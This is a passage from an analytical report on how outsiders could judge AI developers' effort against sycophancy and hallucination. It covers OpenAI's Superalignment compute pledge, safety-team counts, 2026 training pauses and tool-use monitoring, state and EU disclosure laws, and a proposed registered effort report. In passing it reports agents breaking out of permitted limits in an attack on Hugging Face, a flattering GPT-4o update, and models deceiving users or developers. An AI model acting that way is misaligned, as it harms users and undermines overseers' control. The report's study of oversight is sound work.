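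The institute's survey is more useful than the grades. The institute asked companies with technical safety research teams to describe each team and give its approximate number of full-time technical staff. Five of the nine companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta also named teams. None of the team names refers to sycophancy or hallucination. The survey's section on safety practices and teams has no question about spending or computing power.

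Even complete answers would have been hard to interpret, because the institute asked companies to count each person once, under their primary team. If ten engineers on a general post-training team each spent 40 percent of their time reducing hallucination, they would do the work of four full-time people, but a count of safety teams would include none of them. The institute also asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research, which would have helped, but OpenAI's list doesn't make the distinction.

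Reorganizations also distort staff counts. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems much smarter than people, and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Goldman (2024), OpenAI planned to fold the team into its broader research. A count of dedicated safety staff would therefore have fallen by about 25, even if they had all continued the same research elsewhere in the company.

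Staff departures from OpenAI are weak evidence about its work on flattery in ChatGPT. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (August 2024) reported that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI system as capable as any person). That is a serious loss of expertise, but a count of departures doesn't include new hires, and these researchers mainly prepared for future systems.

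Job advertisements only show what a company hopes to do. OpenAI invited researchers and engineers to apply when it announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. Many advertisements are also too general to help, since an engineer hired for "post-training" might work on sycophancy, mathematics or both.

Published papers are easier to sort by topic, and they are the only measure in the table that regularly addresses a single failure. The paper by Kalai and colleagues on why models hallucinate is an example. But although most of its authors worked at OpenAI, readers can't learn from it how many OpenAI employees were trying to make ChatGPT more accurate. A company can also publish research on a problem while giving that problem few resources. The Superalignment team published a paper in December 2023, when, according to Kahn's sources, it couldn't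 get the computing power it needed.

Paper counts also depend on the choice of topics. For its indicator on technical safety research, the Future of Life Institute added newer papers and papers from more companies to an existing tracker. It looked for work relevant to extreme risks, such as interpretability (studying what happens inside a model), so a good paper on sycophancy might not qualify. Shares based on small numbers also change easily. If a company publishes 50 safety papers in a year and three concern sycophancy, the share is 6 percent, but reclassifying two more as sycophancy papers raises it to 10 percent.

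OpenAI said in its survey response that it had budgeted $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health and had received more than 1,000 applications. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, $2 million would buy a little under seven staff-years. The money is useful support for independent researchers, but it doesn't pay for fixing ChatGPT, and mental health is a broader topic than sycophancy. OpenAI also mentioned its nonprofit foundation's initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and making society more resilient to AI. That figure is even less useful for judging how hard OpenAI worked on any one failure.

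The institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Because companies control what they disclose, it also struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The same difficulty applies to the missing staff numbers, since OpenAI's survey answer is consistent with having hundreds of people working on these problems or very few.

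### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made an unusually specific promise of computing power, or compute, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, which means making AI systems much smarter than humans do what people intend. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

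OpenAI also described this work as additional to its existing efforts on current models such as ChatGPT, including work on addiction and overreliance. So even if it had kept the promise in full, that would have been almost no evidence of effort on sycophancy or hallucination. The episode is still a good test of whether outsiders can check a company's claims about resources.

Ten months later, Kahn reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent. Six people familiar with its work told him the team got a much smaller amount through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers could also request extra capacity between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. One source said the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious projects. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

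The sources were anonymous and had reasons to be unhappy with the company, but their account is fairly credible. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The sources also disagreed about when the trouble started, which people repeating an agreed story would probably have avoided. Five said it worsened after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the beginning.

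It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise could mean several things. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The table applies the three interpretations the source mentioned to an invented company that has secured enough chips by the time of the pledge to provide 100 units of computing power a year.

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
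|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Very little until the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

On the third interpretation, a team that received 1 percent in its first year would be exactly on schedule. The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had already secured, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. If the invented company's total doubled every year, it would have 1,500 units over the four years, and the promised amount would be 5.3 percent of that on the first interpretation and 1.3 percent on the other two. Someone who thought the company had promised a fifth of all its computing power would overestimate the pledge by a factor of about 4 to 15.

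If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI gave its main team on the problem much lower priority than the announcement implied, though his reporting doesn't prove that the company broke the literal promise. If OpenAI planned to provide most of the computing power later, it could have told the team so.

In July 2024, five U.S. senators sent OpenAI a letter asking what steps it would take to meet the pledge or, if it didn't intend to, what percentage of its computing resources it was dedicating to safety research. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years. It added that it had always intended the commitment for safety work throughout the company, not for one team.

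OpenAI was partly right, since the original announcement mentioned many teams. But the announcement limited their contribution to superintelligence alignment and listed the safety of current models separately. If any safety work now counted, OpenAI could include the filters and tests it already needed for ChatGPT, and might meet the 20 percent target without doing anything new.

To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 5, 2023, which work qualified, and how much computing power OpenAI had since used for that work. OpenAI gave none of this in the announcement or its 2024 replies. The four years don't end until July 2027, so the company could still publish the figures.

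The pledge was nevertheless more precise than most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Companies often used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept a commitment. OpenAI's pledge included a number and a deadline, but outsiders could not check it because they did not know what the 20 percent was a percentage of.

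### Costly decisions in 2026

A company's decision to delay a product or refuse a contract is better evidence of its priorities than a pledge, which it can make without giving anything up. This holds only if outsiders can work out what the company gave up and why.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The company gave up revenue for a stated reason, but the decision concerned who uses a model and for what, so it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic would also give up revenue to make Claude less flattering. OpenAI's decision to launch the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts is closer to a test of that tradeoff, since the company had to choose between a popular product and a less sycophantic one.

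OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks in 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face had become public. It is uncertain how much OpenAI lost by pausing. It lost very little if it used the chips for other work and still released its next model on time, but if the release slipped by two weeks, it lost two weeks of sales and gave competitors time to catch up. Outsiders would need to know the original release date to tell which happened.

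The pause suggests that OpenAI was willing to put safety ahead of speed, at least briefly. It stands out because, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and three other leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger limit. But OpenAI paused because agents were breaking out of their permitted limits, and a more secure training process wouldn't necessarily make a chatbot more accurate or less likely to flatter users.

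Caution is also hard to distinguish from a reaction to publicity. In a letter to OpenAI that September, Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, cited a Time report in which an OpenAI employee said that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If so, the company knew of similar problems before the public did, and the public attack may have prompted it to act. But the earlier incidents may have been much less serious. The remark comes from one unnamed employee, and Blumenthal was using it to argue for mandatory audits, so it is only weak evidence that OpenAI was reacting to bad press.

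A company's motive matters less for measuring its effort than for predicting whether that effort will last. A two-week pause in training is the same sacrifice whether the company makes it out of caution or embarrassment. But a company that acts mainly in response to headlines will probably do less about persistent failures that rarely make the news, such as invented citations. OpenAI's withdrawal of an o4-mini version in June 2025 is better evidence of caution, because the company's own monitoring prompted it, without a public outcry.

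Anthropic's reassignment of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work involves the largest staffing figure among these decisions. Taking engineers off product work is a real sacrifice, but its size depends on how long the reassignment lasts. One month would amount to 12.5 staff-years, and a full year to 150. Security and privacy have little to do with sycophancy or hallucination, and "reliability" in software engineering usually means keeping a service running, not factual accuracy. The move is therefore evidence of general caution. It could even have slowed work on everyday failures if some of the engineers had been improving Claude's answers.

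OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's tool use is a continuing expense. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the compute cost "significant" but gives no figure, and a company might reasonably use that word for a wide range of costs. For example, if tool use takes half of the computing power used to answer users and checking adds 5 percent to that half, monitoring increases the total by 2.5 percent. If tool use takes 80 percent and checking adds 30 percent to that share, the increase is 24 percent.

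OpenAI could publish the percentage without revealing how many chips it has. But even an exact figure would be poor evidence of how hard it works on sycophancy or hallucination. The monitoring covers only use that involves tools, so it excludes an ordinary chat in which the model praises a bad business plan. OpenAI presents the system as protection against misaligned behavior and doesn't mention flattery or factual errors. It also introduced the system with its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, so some of the resources spent on monitoring may have been necessary to release such a powerful model at all.

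### Is safety work too embedded to count?

Developers can reasonably object that counting safety teams or safety budgets will miss much of the work if safety is part of ordinary training. After Leike resigned in 2024, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for close feedback, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". OpenAI told the senators that it applies safety protocols at every stage. It attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of responses in reinforcement learning.

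It is hard to attribute resources to a single problem when the same work serves several purposes. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of computing power and five reward signals, one of which discourages sycophancy. Dividing the computing power equally assigns 20 units to sycophancy. But if removing that signal would save only 3 units, one could also say the work on sycophancy used 3. Both figures are defensible, and a company could publish whichever made it look better. Similarly, a small safety team doesn't prove neglect, since people on other teams may be doing most of the work.

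However, this objection applies mainly to the shared training run. Before the run, someone has to decide what counts as sycophancy, build a test, compare the automated grader with human judgments and try possible fixes, many of which will fail. A company can record the time and computing power for these tasks without dividing up the cost of the run. Chen and colleagues could report the cost of working on each failure because they ran separate experiments for each one.

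OpenAI also seems able to count some of this work. Its managers set a computing budget for the Superalignment team every quarter and decided on individual requests for more. The company then assured the senators that it was upholding a company-wide 20 percent commitment to safety. To know that, it needed some way to decide which work counted and add it up. The method may be rough, but outsiders would learn more from a rough figure with an explanation than from the assurance alone.

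Embedded work should also leave a record. If a developer trains every new model against sycophancy, it presumably measures the result each time to know whether the training worked. It could publish those scores without working out what resources the training took. OpenAI's system cards for its everyday chat models since GPT-5 don't include them, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI is doing embedded work on sycophancy or none at all.

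## Whether transparency rules could supply the missing evidence

Governments can require developers to publish information they have so far chosen not to. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that make large AI developers disclose safety information. Very little of that information would help anyone judge how hard a developer worked on sycophancy or hallucination. The state laws concern catastrophes. The EU law covers more, but the most useful details go to regulators rather than the public.

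### Three state laws about catastrophes

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to an unofficial copy of the law in AGORA, a library of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card.

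A catastrophic risk under this law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. If a chatbot flattered 500 people, in separate conversations, into giving up their medication, the total harm could far exceed the threshold, but it wouldn't come from a single incident or from any of the three listed kinds of conduct. Deception counts as a reportable incident only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk, so falsely telling a user that a task is finished doesn't qualify.

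The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which finalized New York's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define catastrophic risk almost identically. A wider definition would help, but it wouldn't be enough to show how hard a developer worked, because none of the three laws requires a developer to disclose staff, money or computing power. A developer has to describe how it applies mitigations, but not which ones it tried without success.

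The developer also decides, in its own framework, when a change to a model is large enough to require a new report. OpenAI said its April 2025 update to GPT-4o made "subtle changes" to the model's responses, so under such a rule it could have argued that no report was due.

SB 53's ban on false statements is just as narrow. It prohibits a developer from misleading the public about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, but not from falsely claiming to have worked hard to reduce flattery, though general consumer-protection laws might. The act's new whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents. The OpenAI employees who reportedly discussed the GPT-4o update's sycophancy on Slack probably wouldn't have qualified, though an older California law protects other staff who report violations.

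The rule on redactions is worth copying. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from a required document, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. When a result is missing from a voluntary system card, it could be secret, it could be bad, or it might not exist. A marked redaction would at least show that the result exists.

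### Wider duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering ordinary failures. Since August 2, 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document how they trained and tested each model, the test results, and how much computing power the training took. The European Commission's AI Office can request this documentation. For the most capable models, the documentation must also describe any adversarial testing and any changes such as alignment training.

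This duty isn't limited to catastrophes. A regulator could ask OpenAI for any sycophancy results since GPT-5, and the answer might show whether the company had kept testing. But the Act doesn't specifically require a developer to test for flattery, and the total computing power for a training run doesn't show how much went into addressing one failure. The public doesn't see the file, only a summary of the training data, and companies that build on a model receive a description of its capabilities and limitations.

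Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Signatories also report on the systemic risks of their most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused.

The code names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means distorting beliefs or behavior on a large scale or among people who make high-stakes decisions, so praising one user's bad business plan probably falls outside it. The code also lists a tendency to hallucinate among the model traits that could contribute to a systemic risk. This listing gives developers a reason to measure hallucination but doesn't require them to publish the rate.

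| Rule | Does it cover sycophancy or ordinary hallucination? | What must developers disclose? | Who sees it? | Who checks, and with what penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly; it covers test results in general | Results, training methods and total computing power, but no figures per failure | Mostly regulators, on request | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
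| EU Code of Practice | Hallucination only as a possible source of a larger risk | Results and mitigations for systemic risks | AI Office; the public sees some summaries | AI Office and some outside evaluators; no separate penalty |
| California SB 53 | No | Summaries of results and an account of mitigations, but no resources | The public; the state gets confidential reports on internal use | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
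| New York RAISE Act | No | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | A new state office and the attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Much the same, plus an audit report from 2028 | The public, with redactions; the state gets confidential reports | Outside auditors and the attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | Not specifically | No binding duty | Unclear | An outside auditor and a board committee; no legal penalty |

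The accord in the last row is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised to police themselves. An outside auditor with a broad assignment could examine a company's work on everyday failures, but no court could make the company give an auditor that assignment.

### Enforcement so far

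The EU penalties are the largest. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Even for a developer with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether California's law is working. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months, but these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The state's first report on safety incidents, due from January 1, 2027, will be anonymized and aggregated, so it won't reveal which developer had a problem.

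Developers can also face a penalty for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues warn that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, even before most of these laws took effect.

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that by late November New York had launched a registration portal and its attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit, the latter on November 17. Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect. A new research center at Binghamton University will help review their safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Registration identifies a company and its owners but provides no information about the company's work on hallucination.

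The office that runs the New York system can write rules, and from 2028 its annual reports can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could discuss everyday failures in those reports, but it would probably need a change in the law to demand regular data on them. California's annual review of its law's definitions covers which models and companies count as "frontier", but not what counts as catastrophic risk. The laws also face political pressure. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes New York's approach as being in tension with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal law.

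Illinois goes furthest in checking developers' compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer will check its compliance each year. The auditor can read unredacted versions of what the developer published, but the developer may require this to be done on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit report must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

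These audits check compliance with duties about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could approve a company's work without learning whether anyone there works on sycophancy. Audits that covered sycophancy would be very useful. SB 315 also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Extending that requirement to sycophancy and hallucination would make it much easier to track scores from one model to the next.

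According to The Paypers, New York's governor signed a chatbot law in October 2026 that restricts emotionally manipulative or sycophantic responses to minors from June 2027. The law regulates what chatbots do, but companies will need some kind of test to know whether they comply. If a dispute reaches court, the developer may have to explain how it defined sycophancy, how often it found sycophantic responses and what it did next.

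### What investigators and courts can obtain

An investigator can ask for records that no system card includes. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots. The recipients included OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, but not Anthropic. The commission asked how the companies test for harm before and after release and how they make money from user engagement. The answers could show how much weight a company gives to flattery when it brings users back.

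The orders show what the commission asked, but the companies' answers are confidential unless the commission publishes findings from them, which can take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published a staff report in September 2024. At the same pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029, when most of today's models will be gone.

State attorneys general have focused more directly on sycophancy. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to leading AI companies about sycophantic and delusional answers, asking them to test for such answers before release and to let independent auditors publish findings without the company's approval. A letter can't compel a company to reply, and this one didn't reveal how much work any company had done. An attorney general can also formally demand documents, as Texas did in August 2025 when it investigated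 Meta and Character.AI over chatbots marketed as mental-health support. Documents obtained this way usually stay confidential unless the state brings a case.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials at US agencies, shows what such a demand might include. They ask what OpenAI knew about sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, who approved the release, how the update scored on internal tests and what score it needed to pass. They also ask which fixes the company made afterwards and how it checked them. These questions cover many of the gaps in OpenAI's two postmortems. But they don't ask how many people worked on the problem or how much computing power was available to them. The brief does cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing by April 2025, which internal records could confirm or refute.

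Lawsuits could reveal the most, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages, test results and staffing records. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that the company had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week, and that its systems had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

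If internal records confirm the first allegation, they would be strong evidence that OpenAI gave safety testing too little weight in that release. Confirming the second would show that the company could detect a danger but had not built an adequate response. But the complaint presents only the family's side, and they made these claims before discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. The complaint also mainly concerns self-harm, with flattery as a possible contributing cause.

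Evidence from discovery often stays under a protective order, and a settlement can keep it from reaching a public trial. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several lawsuits by families. Court records are also selective, in the opposite way from system cards, because plaintiffs' lawyers look for the most damaging messages. Ten emails about ignored warnings could decide a case without showing how many people the company had working on sycophancy.

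Investigations and lawsuits usually follow serious harm, so they are a poor source of regular evidence about a chatbot that invents citations at a steady rate.

### What medicine learned from registering trials

Medical researchers faced a similar problem with selective results. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) records of 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published about them. The FDA had judged 51 percent of the trials positive, but of those published, 94 percent appeared positive. Turner's team could discover this only because drug companies had also given the FDA their unfavorable trials.

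Clinical trial registration makes this kind of selection easier to detect. Before enrolling patients, researchers record the trial in a public database and specify the main outcome they will measure. Leading medical journals began requiring registration for publication in 2005, and a 2007 US law required sponsors of many trials to register them and post the results.

Some evidence suggests that this discipline matters. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had begun registering their trials in advance. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because standard care also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

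Many clinical trial sponsors ignored the rules on posting results. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in The Lancet in 2020 that of 4,209 trials due to post results under US law, 64 percent had posted them, 41 percent on time. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA hadn't imposed any. A disclosure rule for AI would probably work no better if companies expected regulators to overlook missing reports.

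Researchers also changed their chosen outcomes after registering them. In 2009, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues found that the main outcome in the published article differed from the registered one in 31 percent of 147 properly registered trials. When the team could tell which result a change favored, it was usually a significant one. Goldacre's team later checked 67 trials in five leading journals and wrote to the editors about problems in 58. The journals published only 23 of the letters.

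So registration let others catch researchers who switched outcomes, though it didn't stop the switching. Outsiders have no comparable way to tell whether a developer has published only its best sycophancy result.

Researchers usually see a drug trial's results only near the end, but an AI developer can run the same sycophancy test on hundreds of versions of a model while training it. A developer that registers the test a week before release may already know the score. A useful register would therefore need questions the developer hasn't used, preferably held by someone else, and a list of the tests the developer ran during development. Reuel and colleagues include registration in their broader framework for reporting AI evaluations, but their evaluation cards leave it to separate systems.

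### A specimen effort report

Each major model would come with an effort report on one failure class. The developer would send its test plan to an independent registry before running the final tests. The registry could keep the plan sealed until the release, so competitors wouldn't learn about an unannounced model. The figures below are invented.

| Item | Specimen entry for sycophancy |
|---|---|
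| Main test, registered before the final run | Share of 1,000 unsound plans that the model praises; must be 8% or lower |
| Other registered tests | Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects (1,000 cases, no limit); needlessly criticizing a sound plan (1,000 cases, must be 5% or lower) |
| Results for the old and new models on the same tests | Praise: 12% and 7%; abandoned answers: 9% and 8%; needless criticism: 4% and 7% |
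| Fixes tried | Six: two used, three ineffective, one effective but harmful to instruction-following |
| Staff time | 20 to 50 staff-months |
| Computing power for separate experiments | 0.1 to 0.5% of the amount used for post-training |
| Launch decisions affected | First candidate delayed nine days after praising 15% of unsound plans; final model released despite missing the limit on needless criticism |
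| Changes to the registered plan | None |

This developer could truthfully write in an ordinary system card that it had cut sycophancy from 12 to 7 percent. The full report shows that the model praises bad plans less often but has become noticeably more critical of good ones. The drop in abandoned answers, from 9 to 8 percent, is small enough to be chance.

The report is also much better evidence of effort. The nine-day delay shows a bad score affected a release. The decision to launch despite missing another limit shows the developer was willing to make exceptions, which it should have to explain. The four rejected fixes help readers judge how hard the problem is.

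Registration would make it harder for a developer that had done little to appear to have done a lot. In the earlier invented example, such a developer had a 0.15 chance of producing an impressive account, and the account raised the probability of high effort to 80 percent. If registration and checking cut that chance to 0.05, an impressive account would raise the probability to about 92 percent. The failure's persistence would then favor "hard" over "tractable" by 3.2 to 1, up from 2.5 to 1.

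Regulators could start by requiring reports only on sycophancy and hallucination from the developers already covered by the $500 million threshold, then see whether anyone uses the reports. The best results to require first would be those comparing older and newer models on the same tests, because OpenAI already reruns older models on many of its tests.

### Objections and replies

Developers will object that effort reports would expose trade secrets. A detailed recipe for a reward signal or an exact figure for computing power could help a competitor. But a failure rate reveals little about how a company trains its models, and a wide range for staff time reveals even less. The list of failed fixes is more sensitive, since it could save a competitor months of work. A developer could describe the failed fixes in general terms and give the details to an auditor.

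Gaming is harder to prevent. A developer could choose an easy test, set a generous limit or train the model on questions very similar to the test's. It could also count trivial variations as separate fixes to seem more thorough. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to choose their own metrics as well as check the company's. For an effort report, an outside body could write one test for all developers and replace its questions regularly, and each developer could add its own tests. Companies would still find ways to look good, but a registered plan would reveal some of them.

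The paperwork would be cheap for a large company. If each report took 200 hours at $150 an hour, it would cost $30,000. Ten reports would cost $300,000, or 0.06 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Delaying a release by several weeks could cost far more, so the rule should let a developer file a plan quickly. To avoid wasted work, an effort report should draw on records the developer already keeps. Reuel and colleagues observe that forms requiring evaluators to re-enter information have not been widely adopted.

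The strongest objection is that the accounting would be arbitrary, the problem that made OpenAI's 20 percent pledge of computing power impossible to check. The specimen counts only separate experiments, which avoids dividing up a shared training run but understates the full effort. Reporting ranges also helps. If five engineers spent half their time for four months on work that may or may not count, the dispute is over ten staff-months, and totals of 28 and 38 would fall in the same range. Two companies might still count differently, so the figures would be more useful for following one developer over time than for ranking several.

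Transparency rules could also hurt honest developers most. Critics and plaintiffs can quote OpenAI's admission that it had no sycophancy test, and a company that reports four failed fixes gives them more to quote. Lawmakers could limit how courts use these reports, as US courts already limit the use of later repairs as proof of negligence. But if the protection is too broad, a company could escape responsibility for a failure by reporting it.

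A confidential audit could address several of these objections. Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme in which auditors would read internal records and interview staff. The public would get a summary, while the board and in some cases regulators would see the full report. Unlike the state laws, the scheme covers errors that harm users and social effects such as addiction to AI, so it could include hallucination and sycophancy. An auditor might confirm a range for staff time without revealing who did the work.

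The public would still have to trust the auditor, whom the company usually pays. Illinois forbids payments that depend on the result, and Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a separate body to oversee auditors. Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins warn that traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence.

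Audits also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues want a finding to lapse automatically once the conditions behind it change, which for a chatbot could happen within weeks. An auditor can also verify that a team spent 30 staff-months on sycophancy more easily than judge whether it spent them well. Judging that would require the auditor to read the failed experiments and understand why the team abandoned them.
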